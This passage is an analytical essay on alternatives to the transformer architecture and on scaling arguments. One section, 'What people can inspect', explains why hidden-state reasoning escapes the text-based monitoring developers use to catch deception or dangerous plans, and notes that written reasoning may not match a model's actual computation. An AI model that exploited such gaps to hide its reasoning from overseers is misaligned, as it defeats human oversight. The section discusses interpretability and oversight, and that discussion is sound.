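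However, its proportions are unusual. A model with 25 million weights has 32,768 neurons, so a full table would need about a billion entries. For each layer, the trained version stores a compressed table of 32,768 by 256 numbers, about a third of the model's weight count. Only about 5 percent of the neurons are active at a time, and every layer uses the same weights.

Kosowski and colleagues trained BDH with 10 million to 1 billion weights and report that it rivalled GPT-2-style transformers, a 2019 design, on language and translation. In the translation test, a variant with additional gates matched the transformer at every size. But they compared models with equal numbers of weights, not equal compute. Because BDH reuses its weights in every layer, each weight is used in several times as many operations per token as in a transformer, unless the software skips the idle neurons. A test at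 equal compute against a recent design such as Kimi Linear would be much better evidence of whether BDH could replace transformers.

### BDH-CQ and its price

BDH-CQ, which Pathway released in August 2026, combines the recurrent memory with hidden-state reasoning. It reads a puzzle's examples one by one and updates its memory, S, after each. It then encodes the new grid as a set of working vectors, H, and revises them a preset number of times using the memory, H ← F(H, S), before decoding the answer. Because its weights stay fixed throughout and it needs no puzzle identification numbers, BDH-CQ can attempt puzzles it was not trained on, which HRM and TRM cannot do.

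BDH-CQ, which has 150 million weights, solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5 percent. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds on a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2 percent at $0.040 per puzzle. In July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, which reduced its cost per puzzle from about 57 times that of BDH-CQ to about 11 times.

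That change shows that price is only a rough measure of computation, since both architectures stayed the same. Pathway (2026) acknowledges that its own figure comes from hardware time and that the others may be API prices, which also cover overheads and profit. Engdahl and colleagues also give a figure of $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting that solved the same 118 puzzles. At that cost, Luna would cost only about three times as much as BDH-CQ.

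The scores aren't quite comparable either. ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden puzzles and notes that the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easier. HRM's score dropped from 41 percent on the public set to 32 percent on the hidden one. Pathway also trained BDH-CQ specifically on ARC-style puzzles, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model.

People outside Pathway have reproduced the score. Two of the auditors are co-authors of the paper, and they tested the system without access to its weights. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, also replicated the result, and Pathway lists him among its investors and advisers. The score is probably sound, but its cause is harder to establish because Pathway keeps the update rules and training recipe secret. Outsiders therefore can't train an ordinary transformer of the same size in the same way, as ARC Prize did when it tested HRM.

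BDH-CQ's score rose with more rounds of hidden reasoning, from 21 percent at low effort to 27 at medium and 29.5 at high. Engdahl and colleagues also mention early pretraining experiments on models with 1 to 600 billion weights, in which the loss followed scaling laws like the transformer's, but they give no test scores for them.

### The Continuous Thought Machine

Llion Jones, another author of the 2017 paper, argues that research is stuck on the transformer. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company he co-founded, developed the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), which uses the timing of its neurons' activity to carry information.

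*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network that runs for a number of internal steps, called ticks, on a single input. Each neuron has its own small set of weights, which it applies to its last few inputs. The network then measures how closely pairs of neurons fire in step by multiplying their activity at each tick and adding up the results. The total is 2 if both neurons fire at ticks 1 and 3, but 0 if one of them fires at ticks 2 and 4 instead, although each neuron is equally active. Learned factors can make older ticks count less.

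These totals determine the final answer and the queries the network uses to attend to the input again. CTM therefore still uses attention, but only the queries change from tick to tick, while the keys and values stay the same.

The CTM trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports that it classified 72 percent of a sample of 1,000 images correctly. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, reaches about 76 percent on the full test, and the best vision transformers passed 90 percent by 2022 with far more training images. CTM also receives its images through a convolutional network, so part of its accuracy comes from that component. Its ImageNet score gives no reason to expect it to replace transformers, though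 its use of time within the network is interesting.

### Designs with narrower aims

Other designs, such as Fujitsu's PHOTON, aim to make models cheaper. Neural operators are networks for physics that learn to turn one continuous quantity into another, such as the current pattern of air flow into the pattern an hour later. A common type breaks the pattern into waves, multiplies each wave by learned weights and adds the waves up again. Success in simulating air flow has little bearing on whether transformers are sufficient, because a general system could use a neural operator as a tool. Some designs are meant to supply abilities that critics say transformers lack. These include JEPA, which predicts abstract descriptions of a scene, and networks that keep learning after release.

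### From puzzles to general ability

The argument for replacing transformers with these designs is that they score well at a tiny size, so larger versions should be generally capable. That follows only if the score reflects a general skill and that skill grows with size.

HRM and TRM do badly on both counts. Their ARC scores depend on training with the test puzzles' own examples, and the TRM design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling TRM's layers made it worse on Sudoku, probably because it had too little data, and the published results include no scaling law for TRM. Engdahl and colleagues report that a billion-weight version of HRM for text has since done well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which is better evidence of breadth than any puzzle score.

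BDH-CQ infers rules from examples, and Engdahl and colleagues tested how far this ability extends. It applied new colour codes without error, even with eight colours to remember. When the examples showed how to sort two to four bars by length, it was almost perfect with five bars, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In another set of puzzles, the number of markers showed how far to move a shape. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 when the examples included that number of markers and none of 120 when they didn't. A person who understood the rule would find four markers no harder than three, so the system seems to have stored particular cases without learning how the count sets the distance.

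A larger model might overcome these failures, as larger transformers overcame many of theirs. Language models that scored below 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2025 have successors that score 98.5 percent. But this progress also weakens the argument from puzzles. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still declines to call it general intelligence because the games, unlike the real world, are closed-ended. BDH-CQ's score of 29.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest version, can't support a stronger conclusion.

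The useful part of these designs may be the refinement loop. Repeated refinement doubled HRM's score, and an ordinary transformer in the same loop gained almost as much. If hidden-state reasoning proves valuable at scale, it will most likely be used in a transformer that repeats some of its layers.

### What people can inspect

Hidden-state reasoning makes a model harder to monitor for safety. When a model writes its reasoning as text, developers can read it or have another program scan it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, a report on BDH-CQ, links to a warning from scientists at Google, Meta and OpenAI that AI may soon reason in ways people can't understand, which would increase the risk of misaligned behaviour.

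In tests, BDH-CQ returns a finished grid without showing how it got there. When a grid is partly wrong, Engdahl and colleagues can't tell whether the system found the right rule but applied it incompletely, or found a narrower rule and applied it fully, which would need a different repair.

Written reasoning is already an incomplete record, though. A model can take several internal steps for each one it writes, as in Allen-Zhu's example, and the text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Outsiders often see even less. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize let it carry only its visible notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9 percent with a setup that also preserved a reasoning state that the testers couldn't read, although OpenAI may be able to.

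Hidden state can be partly inspected. People can decode TRM's draft answer after every round, and probes can read some information from a large model's vectors. Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections in BDH that strengthened whenever the text dealt with a particular concept, so its memory may be easier to interpret than most. They found this in small models processing text, and nobody has yet shown that it works for the vectors in which BDH-CQ reasons. Engdahl and colleagues suggest that future systems could put intermediate steps into words when someone needs to verify them. Such an explanation could leave things out, as a chain of thought can, and checking it would require a way to read the hidden state directly.

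## The claim that research is stuck on the transformer

Llion Jones helped to invent the transformer and gave it its name. In 2025 he said he would drastically cut the time he spends on it, because he fears the field is stuck in a local minimum among designs. He made the case in a podcast interview, *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025), and in a talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco, which VentureBeat reported. His argument comes down to three premises:

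- Changes close to the transformer bring only small gains.
- A much better design exists further away.
- Hardware, money and competition for quick results keep researchers from searching there.

In the podcast, Jones said that current networks are so powerful that people with enough patience, compute and data can make them do anything, though he thinks this means forcing them. He is therefore arguing that transformers are not the best design, without concluding that they will fail. His argument counts against their sufficiency only if forcing them takes too much patience, compute or data.

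### The years before the transformer

Jones's main evidence is what happened to recurrent networks. His favourite task used to be character-level language modelling, where a model predicts text one character at a time. Researchers score it in bits per character, which is the usual loss divided by 0.693, so a score of 1 means that the model typically gives the right character a probability of one half. In paper after paper, researchers moved a gate, changed the starting weights or stacked the layers differently, and Jones remembers the scores falling from 1.26 to 1.25 to 1.24. Then his team at Google tried a very deep transformer and got about 1.1, and colleagues suggested that they had mixed up their units. Jones concluded that the transformer had made all those variations on recurrent networks redundant, and he suspects that the same will happen to today's papers on where to put the normalization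 layer.

Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, published the team's results, with Jones as a co-author. These are scores on enwik8, a collection of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, with some additional entries from *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019):

| Model | Weights in training | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
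| Recurrent, HyperNetworks | 27 million | 1.34 |
| Recurrent, hierarchical LSTM | 35 million | 1.32 |
| Recurrent, highway network | 46 million | 1.27 |
| Recurrent, fast-slow LSTM | 47 million | 1.25 |
| Recurrent, multiplicative LSTM | 46 million | 1.24 |
| The same with dynamic evaluation | 46 million | 1.08 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 44 million | 1.11 |
| Transformer, 64 layers | 235 million | 1.06 |
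| All-attention network (2019) | 114 million | 0.98 |

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps, and was the standard design before the transformer. At equal size, the drop from 1.24 to 1.11 bits per character raised the typical probability assigned to the correct character from 42 to 46 percent.

So the jump was real, but the table also contains a result that Jones leaves out. A recurrent network beat the transformer of the same size with the help of dynamic evaluation, which lets a model keep adjusting its weights during the test, learning from the text it has just read. The transformers didn't use dynamic evaluation, and on a cleaned-up version of the same kind of text the transformer stayed narrowly ahead, by 1.18 to 1.19. Still, 1.1 was less of a surprise than the story suggests.

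"Redundant" is also too strong. One of the main subjects of those papers was how a recurrent network should gate what it forgets, and that question matters again in Kimi K3's KDA layers.

Jones has since weakened the parallel himself. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he told a conference in Munich in January 2026 that the transformer was an engineering breakthrough, not an architectural one. He said its components already existed and the gain came from processing all the words of a text at once, which makes processing a thousand words a thousand times faster. He added that most researchers would agree that recurrent networks would work just as well if they could be scaled as effectively. If that is right, the recurrent researchers had a good design that ran badly on the available chips, and were not in a poor basin.

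Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes and compared them by the number of arithmetic operations, which removes the transformer's advantage of working in parallel. The loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is the training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times to reach a better one, and the gap extrapolates to about 77 times at the scale of 2017. The transformer therefore seems to have been the better design per operation as well as the faster one. That supports Jones's original story over his later remark, although the largest networks had only about 29 million weights.

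### Small gains since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues also supply the best evidence that changes close to the transformer bring small gains. They built a "retro" transformer by undoing later improvements to the activation function, normalization, position codes and learning-rate schedule. Its slope was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of two in compute, and all the changes they tested saved less than a factor of ten in total.

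The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicts a 21.7-fold saving at small scale, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that future progress may likewise depend on fundamentally new architectures.

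The study covers research only through 2023. Since then, linear and sparse attention have continued to bring gains, especially on long texts, so the field has not yet reached a local minimum.

We should expect steady small gains whether or not Jones is right, because recurrent networks were also improving before the transformer. On the cleaned-up Wikipedia text, where lower scores are better, recurrent results in papers from 2016 alone ranged from 1.43 for a plain LSTM to 1.27 for the best new design. A transformer of similar size later reached 1.18, which was a smaller improvement. Someone looking at the recurrent scores at the end of 2016 would have seen healthy progress and no sign of a better basin.

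### Brains and spirals

Jones gives two reasons for thinking that a much better design exists. One is that language models can solve a doctoral-level problem and then get something obvious wrong, which people now call jagged intelligence. He takes this as a sign of a fundamental fault in the architecture, but the fault could equally be in the training data or the rewards, and we can't tell which from the unevenness alone.

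The other is a toy problem in which a network has to separate two interlocking spirals of points. An ordinary ReLU network gets every point right by fitting many short straight boundaries, which don't continue the spiral beyond the data. Jones contrasts it with a little-known design whose layers compute the exponential of a matrix. Its boundary is a spiral that continues correctly beyond the data. But matrix exponentials produce rotations and spirals, so the layer suited the problem. Convolutional networks similarly benefit on small image collections from a built-in assumption that is true of the data. It doesn't follow that one design would be much better at everything.

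The human brain is better evidence. Sara Hooker points out in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that brains learn useful representations from far fewer labelled examples than deep networks need, and that their 85 billion neurons run on about as much energy as an electric shaver. So at least one learning system needs far less labelled data and energy than current AI.

The brain isn't necessarily a better *architecture*. Hooker notes that brains learn through local updates, in which each connection changes according to what happens nearby, whereas backpropagation sends an error signal back through the whole network. A brain also doesn't start with random connections, because evolution shaped its initial wiring over hundreds of millions of years. Counting only an infant's few years of experience omits this.

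The architecture landscape compares designs after the same kind of training from ordinary initial weights, so it doesn't include the brain. If the brain's efficiency comes mainly from its learning rule, copying its wiring and training the copy by gradient descent might bring no benefit. Initial weights alone can matter a good deal, as they did when a fully connected image network started with convolutional weights.

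Hooker says the brain suggests that deep networks may not be the only way forward, but she doesn't argue that they are the wrong one. That is a fair reading, and it leaves open how much better the best rival to the transformer would be.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay is better known for explaining why a good design might go unexplored. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

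Her chief example is neural networks themselves. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, but they fetch data through a single narrow channel. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which overloads that channel. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, turned out to do this very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team used much the same idea to do it with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

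A feedback loop then keeps the winning design dominant. Designing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, by the figures Hooker cites, and the chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore optimize for networks that customers already use. An unusual network runs slowly on those chips, so it looks worse than it is and attracts few users, and nobody builds a chip for it. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but slows down drastically on graphics processors and Google's AI chips.

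The transformer is both a product and a cause of this loop. *Lessons from Llion Jones* quotes a talk in which Jones said that his team designed the transformer to run as fast as possible on the hardware of the day, and that hardware is now designed for the transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the worry that specialized chips will favour transformers over text diffusion. Text diffusion is a weak example, since a diffusion model can use the same layers as a transformer. A stronger example would be a design that needs many small, irregular steps in sequence.

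Jones argues that money has also narrowed AI research, and at the TED AI conference he said the same of unprecedented interest and talent. In his view, anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same thing, so people rush. Academics have to fight to publish a strange idea, while a new position code is safe. He doubts that a researcher paid a million dollars a year feels free to try something wild. The transformer, by contrast, came out of lunchtime conversations among people who could spend months on an idea without pressure from management. He also thinks that more people would look for something better if the current technology were worse.

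### Who is searching anyway

Some of this is clearly right, but "prevent" overstates it. Investors have funded Jones's own company, Sakana AI, as well as Pathway and Liquid AI, to build alternatives. An employee who proposed the Continuous Thought Machine to Jones got a week to try it, and the project went on for about eight months. Large developers have also changed course when they had a reason to. Moonshot put recurrent layers into a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and engineers rebuilt the caching software that had made such layers unattractive.

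These efforts either stay close to the transformer or stay small, and the companies that spend the most on training depart from it the least. Jones concedes that the Continuous Thought Machine is not far outside the local minimum, and *Continuous Thought Machines* states that the aim was to share the idea rather than set records.

AI agents make it easier to try new designs, and career risk doesn't deter them. So far, though, searches such as ASI-Arch have discarded designs that run slowly, which favors designs suited to existing hardware and so repeats the hardware lottery. Agents also make the transformer faster, as AlphaEvolve did. The obstacle that Jones describes is real but partly a matter of choice, and a laboratory could remove it for a fraction of its search budget by scoring designs on the number of operations instead of running time.

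### The incumbent's head start in tuning

Chips favour an established design, and the transformer also has years of tuning behind it. Jones said in the podcast that some designs already beat the transformer in published research. They don't displace it because everyone knows how to train, adjust and run transformers, so a rival has to be "obviously crushingly better".

Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem with their LSTMs. They began with a respected 2017 recipe that used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to keep the network from memorizing a small collection of text. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. For both families, they also searched for the best learning rate among eight candidates at each of eleven sizes. This equalized the tuning effort within the study, but not the prior knowledge available for each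 design. They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and concede that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the measured gap or even change the slope.

An established architecture's head start can hide a better rival only if the rival's advantage is not too large. When the transformer was new, Al-Rfou and colleagues had trouble training one with more than ten layers until they made the intermediate layers predict the next character too. Without that addition, their best model scored 1.16 on a validation text instead of 1.06. The transformer still beat recurrent networks within a couple of years, though people had been tuning those for much longer, because its lead was so large. Habit could easily lead researchers to overlook a rival that is twice as efficient, but habit alone is much less likely to make them overlook one that is a thousand times as efficient.

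The exception is a design that does worse than the incumbent in small experiments but better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such designs might exist, and that a researcher with a small budget would drop one before seeing its advantage.

### Kaiser's slope test

Łukasz Kaiser, another author of the 2017 paper, has proposed a standard that would give such designs a chance. A new design may start out 50 times slower than the transformer, he said, but it has to show a better scaling slope, meaning that its loss falls faster as compute grows. He was defending the transformer in a public debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026 against Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI. Pathway's announcement, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), described the event as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match with an applause meter to pick the winner. Pathway hosted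 the debate and supplied a contestant and a moderator, so the applause is worth little as evidence compared with Kaiser's reply.

The scaling law makes this precise. Let the transformer's excess loss be C^(−0.05), the slope that Kaplan and colleagues found, with compute C in units that make this loss 1 at C = 1. A challenger that gets only a fiftieth of the benefit from each operation has an excess loss of (C/50)^(−α). The two are equal when

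C = 50^(α/(α − 0.05))

| Challenger's slope α | Compute at which it catches up | Years until then | Compute it saves at 100 times that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,500 | 5.5 | 100-fold |
| 0.07 | about 880,000 | 9.7 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.06 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 16.6 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.05 | Never | | |

The years in the table are for a developer whose training compute is C = 1 today and grows 4.1-fold a year, a historical rate for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The row for 0.07 is the closest to a real case, because 0.07 is 1.4 times the incumbent's slope and the transformer's slope was also about 1.4 times the LSTM's. A challenger with a slope of 0.06 would eventually overtake the incumbent, but this is useless in practice because nobody will keep increasing compute fourfold a year for the 17 years needed to reach the crossing.

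The handicap matters as much as the slope. If a suitable chip cut the handicap from 50 to 5, the challenger with a slope of 0.10 would catch up at 25 instead of 2,500, and the one with a slope of 0.06 at 15,625 instead of 16 billion. The hardware lottery does the most harm by increasing the handicap, which can postpone the crossing beyond any budget, though it doesn't change which design wins in the end.

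A laboratory can run the test before the crossing. Suppose it trains both designs at C = 1 and C = 100. The transformer's excess loss falls by 21 percent, from 1 to 0.79. A challenger with a slope of 0.10 falls by 37 percent, from 1.48 to 0.93, so it is still behind but clearly catching up. With a slope of 0.06, the challenger's excess loss falls by only 24 percent, and a badly chosen learning rate could hide the difference from the transformer's 21 percent.

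Measured slopes depend on the text, the tokens and the floor as well as the design, so two designs can be meaningfully compared only if they share all three. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.05 for transformers with the floor at zero. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 with the floor at 1.9, and they cite another team's 0.154 with different text and tokens. Even when the conditions match, long extrapolations are very sensitive to the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25 percent, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

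Kaiser's standard is fair to designs that start out slow, and much more lenient than the rules of the automated searches, which would discard a design 50 times slower after its first run. But it favours efficient use of compute. A network that learned as much from a tenth of the text, but used more computation on each token, might fail the test and still be valuable where text is scarce. Plotting loss against the amount of text as well as against compute would show this advantage.

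### Evidence that would decide

Small changes to the transformer can't show whether it sits in a broad optimum or a local minimum, because in both cases most changes fail and the successful ones help a little. Telling the two apart requires testing designs far from the transformer. One such design with a steeper scaling curve, under equal tuning and over two or three orders of magnitude of compute, would be enough to show that the transformer is in the wrong basin. No comparable result can prove that it is in the right one, and failed searches make that more likely only to the extent that they could have found a better design.

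Searches that start far from the transformer could show whether its basin is wide. It would have to be if they kept arriving, through successive edits, at feed-forward layers plus some way of looking up individual tokens, whereas stopping at several unrelated designs with similar losses would mean the transformer's basin is one of many. Researchers who started from control theory and others who started from networks that write each other's weights have already ended up with close relatives of linear attention, but this may be because they were designing for the same chips. A search that counted operations and ignored running time would remove that influence.

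A laboratory could check separately for the effect of tuning by giving the rival and the transformer the same additional tuning effort and measuring how fast each improves. If the rival's loss keeps dropping after the transformer's has levelled off, the first comparison was premature.

The LSTM is a good place to begin, because Jones's parallel depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, so a much more thorough search for LSTM settings at those sizes is feasible. If it raised the LSTM's slope from 0.067 to about 0.09, the largest architectural advance in their accounting would be mostly due to chips and tuning, and there would be less reason to expect another. If the slope did not change, then skilled people did spend years improving a design while one with a steeper slope lay outside their basin.

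## The argument that scaling transformers will be enough

People who expect transformers to reach general intelligence don't have to prove Jones wrong about a better design. They only need a design that is good enough and keeps improving with size. Their argument has four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as compute grows.
2. A lower loss, with reinforcement learning on top, brings broad ability.
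3. Developers can keep adding compute and data.
4. General intelligence needs no ability that this process fails to produce.

Leaders of AI companies have defended versions of this argument in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes AI development in three steps: build a large computer, use it to train a model that predicts text, then draw out the abilities the model has acquired. The coding company Magic goes further. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) calls pretraining, reinforcement learning for agents and long contexts "sufficient" to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research. This is a narrower goal than general intelligence, though Magic presumably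 expects the automated researchers to achieve the rest.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known defence of scaling is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, though it doesn't mention transformers. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on what people know about a problem. Chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed it to the falling cost of computation and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

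The essay supports training large networks by gradient descent, but that description fits a large recurrent network as well as a transformer. It also gives no reason to think that today's leading method will be the last one, and Sutton himself doubts that it will be. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. On that view, the bitter lesson could count against language models, because they depend on a huge amount of human writing.

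### From lower loss to broader ability

Of the four premises, the one about loss has the most evidence. Kaplan and colleagues found regular curves in 2020, and Magic's team still found them in 2026. The main objection is that, under the simple power law, each further 11 percent cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Better prediction should make a model more capable because text records the results of thinking. If a text reads "347 plus 586 is", a model that hasn't memorized the sum can reliably predict 933 only by adding. On this basis, Pachocki links a model's abilities to its loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 began to produce major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they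 will be.

The weak point is that the scaling law forecasts loss, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between loss and abilities is extrapolated from a few models at one company, which was improving many other things at the same time. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results arrived when Pachocki says they did, but questions how much of the jump the lower loss caused.

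Magic found a case in which the model with the lower loss solved fewer problems. On worked solutions to mathematical problems, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a clearly lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.619 bits per byte against 0.678. But after each company's own reinforcement learning, Nemotron solved 27 percent of a set of competition problems and DeepSeek solved 65 percent. Magic's team suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker. Magic's own models behaved as the premise predicts. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the larger of two solved 72 percent of the problems, and the smaller, which had a tenth of the pretraining compute, solved 31 percent.

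### The disappointment of GPT-4.5

Late in 2024, the argument seemed to be in trouble. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reporters had found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's model, called Orion internally, improved on its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

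Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to GPT-4.5, said its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. The simple scaling law predicts that this would lower the loss by 11 percent, but by OpenAI's later figures it fell from about 0.91 to 0.876, or 3.7 percent. The law could still hold for the part of the loss that a model can remove, depending on the entropy of the code that OpenAI tests on, which is unknown. If that entropy were 0.6, the removable part would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.276, or 11 percent.

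The bigger disappointment was in ability. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki's post by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese news site IT之家 lists these figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

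| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, mostly through reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

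By 2025, the argument that scaling up pretraining alone would be enough was weakening, while the version that adds reinforcement learning was getting stronger. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the original index, found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures after reasoning models arrived. Progress continued at the old rate on the fourth, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting. If they are right, reinforcement learning, the stage that brought the largest gains, mainly improves models on the kinds of tasks developers focus on, which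 is a problem for a claim about broad ability.

### Whether compute and text can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, and the millionfold increase that would halve the loss takes fifteen. Developers can increase training compute faster than this for a while by devoting more of their chips to a single training run, but not indefinitely.

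Text is harder to increase. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. For the best result, the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Since compute grows with the product of the two, 100 times the compute requires roughly 10 times the text.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human writing, adjusted for quality, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion. If all of that was distinct human text, training sets could grow about ninefold, which would support about 80 times the compute. By the simple law, that would lower the loss by 20 percent before the text ran out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was referring to this limit when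 he told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

Developers have several ways around the limit. They can buy private text, use images and video, or have one model write training text for another. Understanding AI quotes a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it trained successfully and then kept in-house to improve its cheaper Sonnet model. A model can learn little that is new from its own writing unless something outside the model checks it. Good artificial text is easiest to produce in programming and mathematics, where a program can run code and a proof checker can test a proof. Reinforcement learning favors the same fields because it needs a reward. Nobody has an equally easy check for a legal strategy or a company reorganization.

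Compute mattered less in 2026 than one would expect from the argument. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Most of the newer models therefore used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, yet they are much more capable.

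### What the models could do in 2026

The most impressive evidence for the argument is the models' work in mathematics. Their proofs of VP ≠ VNP settled a question that had been open since the 1970s. Pachocki describes OpenAI's mathematicians watching answers to problems they had long thought about arrive one after another in a single chat thread. A sceptic who expected language models only to recombine existing writing would not have predicted this.

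Software tasks show a longer trend. The evaluation organization METR measures tasks by how long they take a human programmer, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this length as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last estimate has a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few hard enough to test it. Claude Mythos later reached about 16 hours, or two working days.

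The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises several objections to this trend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and that the results are much lower if the bar is 80 percent. He also argues that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, not from scale. The reliability objection applies to everyone who makes the scaling argument, since an employee who fails half of all two-day assignments doesn't match a skilled worker, but the objection about tools applies only to people who claim that a network alone will be enough.

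Real work is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. On METR's benchmark, the best models had passed those lengths months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on the benchmark greatly overestimate what AI can do on the job, and that the gap is widening.

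Naam is right about the success rates, but they rose quickly. In March they were 23 percent for the shorter tasks and 13 percent for the longer ones, and within seven months the first had doubled and the second had nearly tripled. Agents were also better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

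### The faster fall in loss since February 2026

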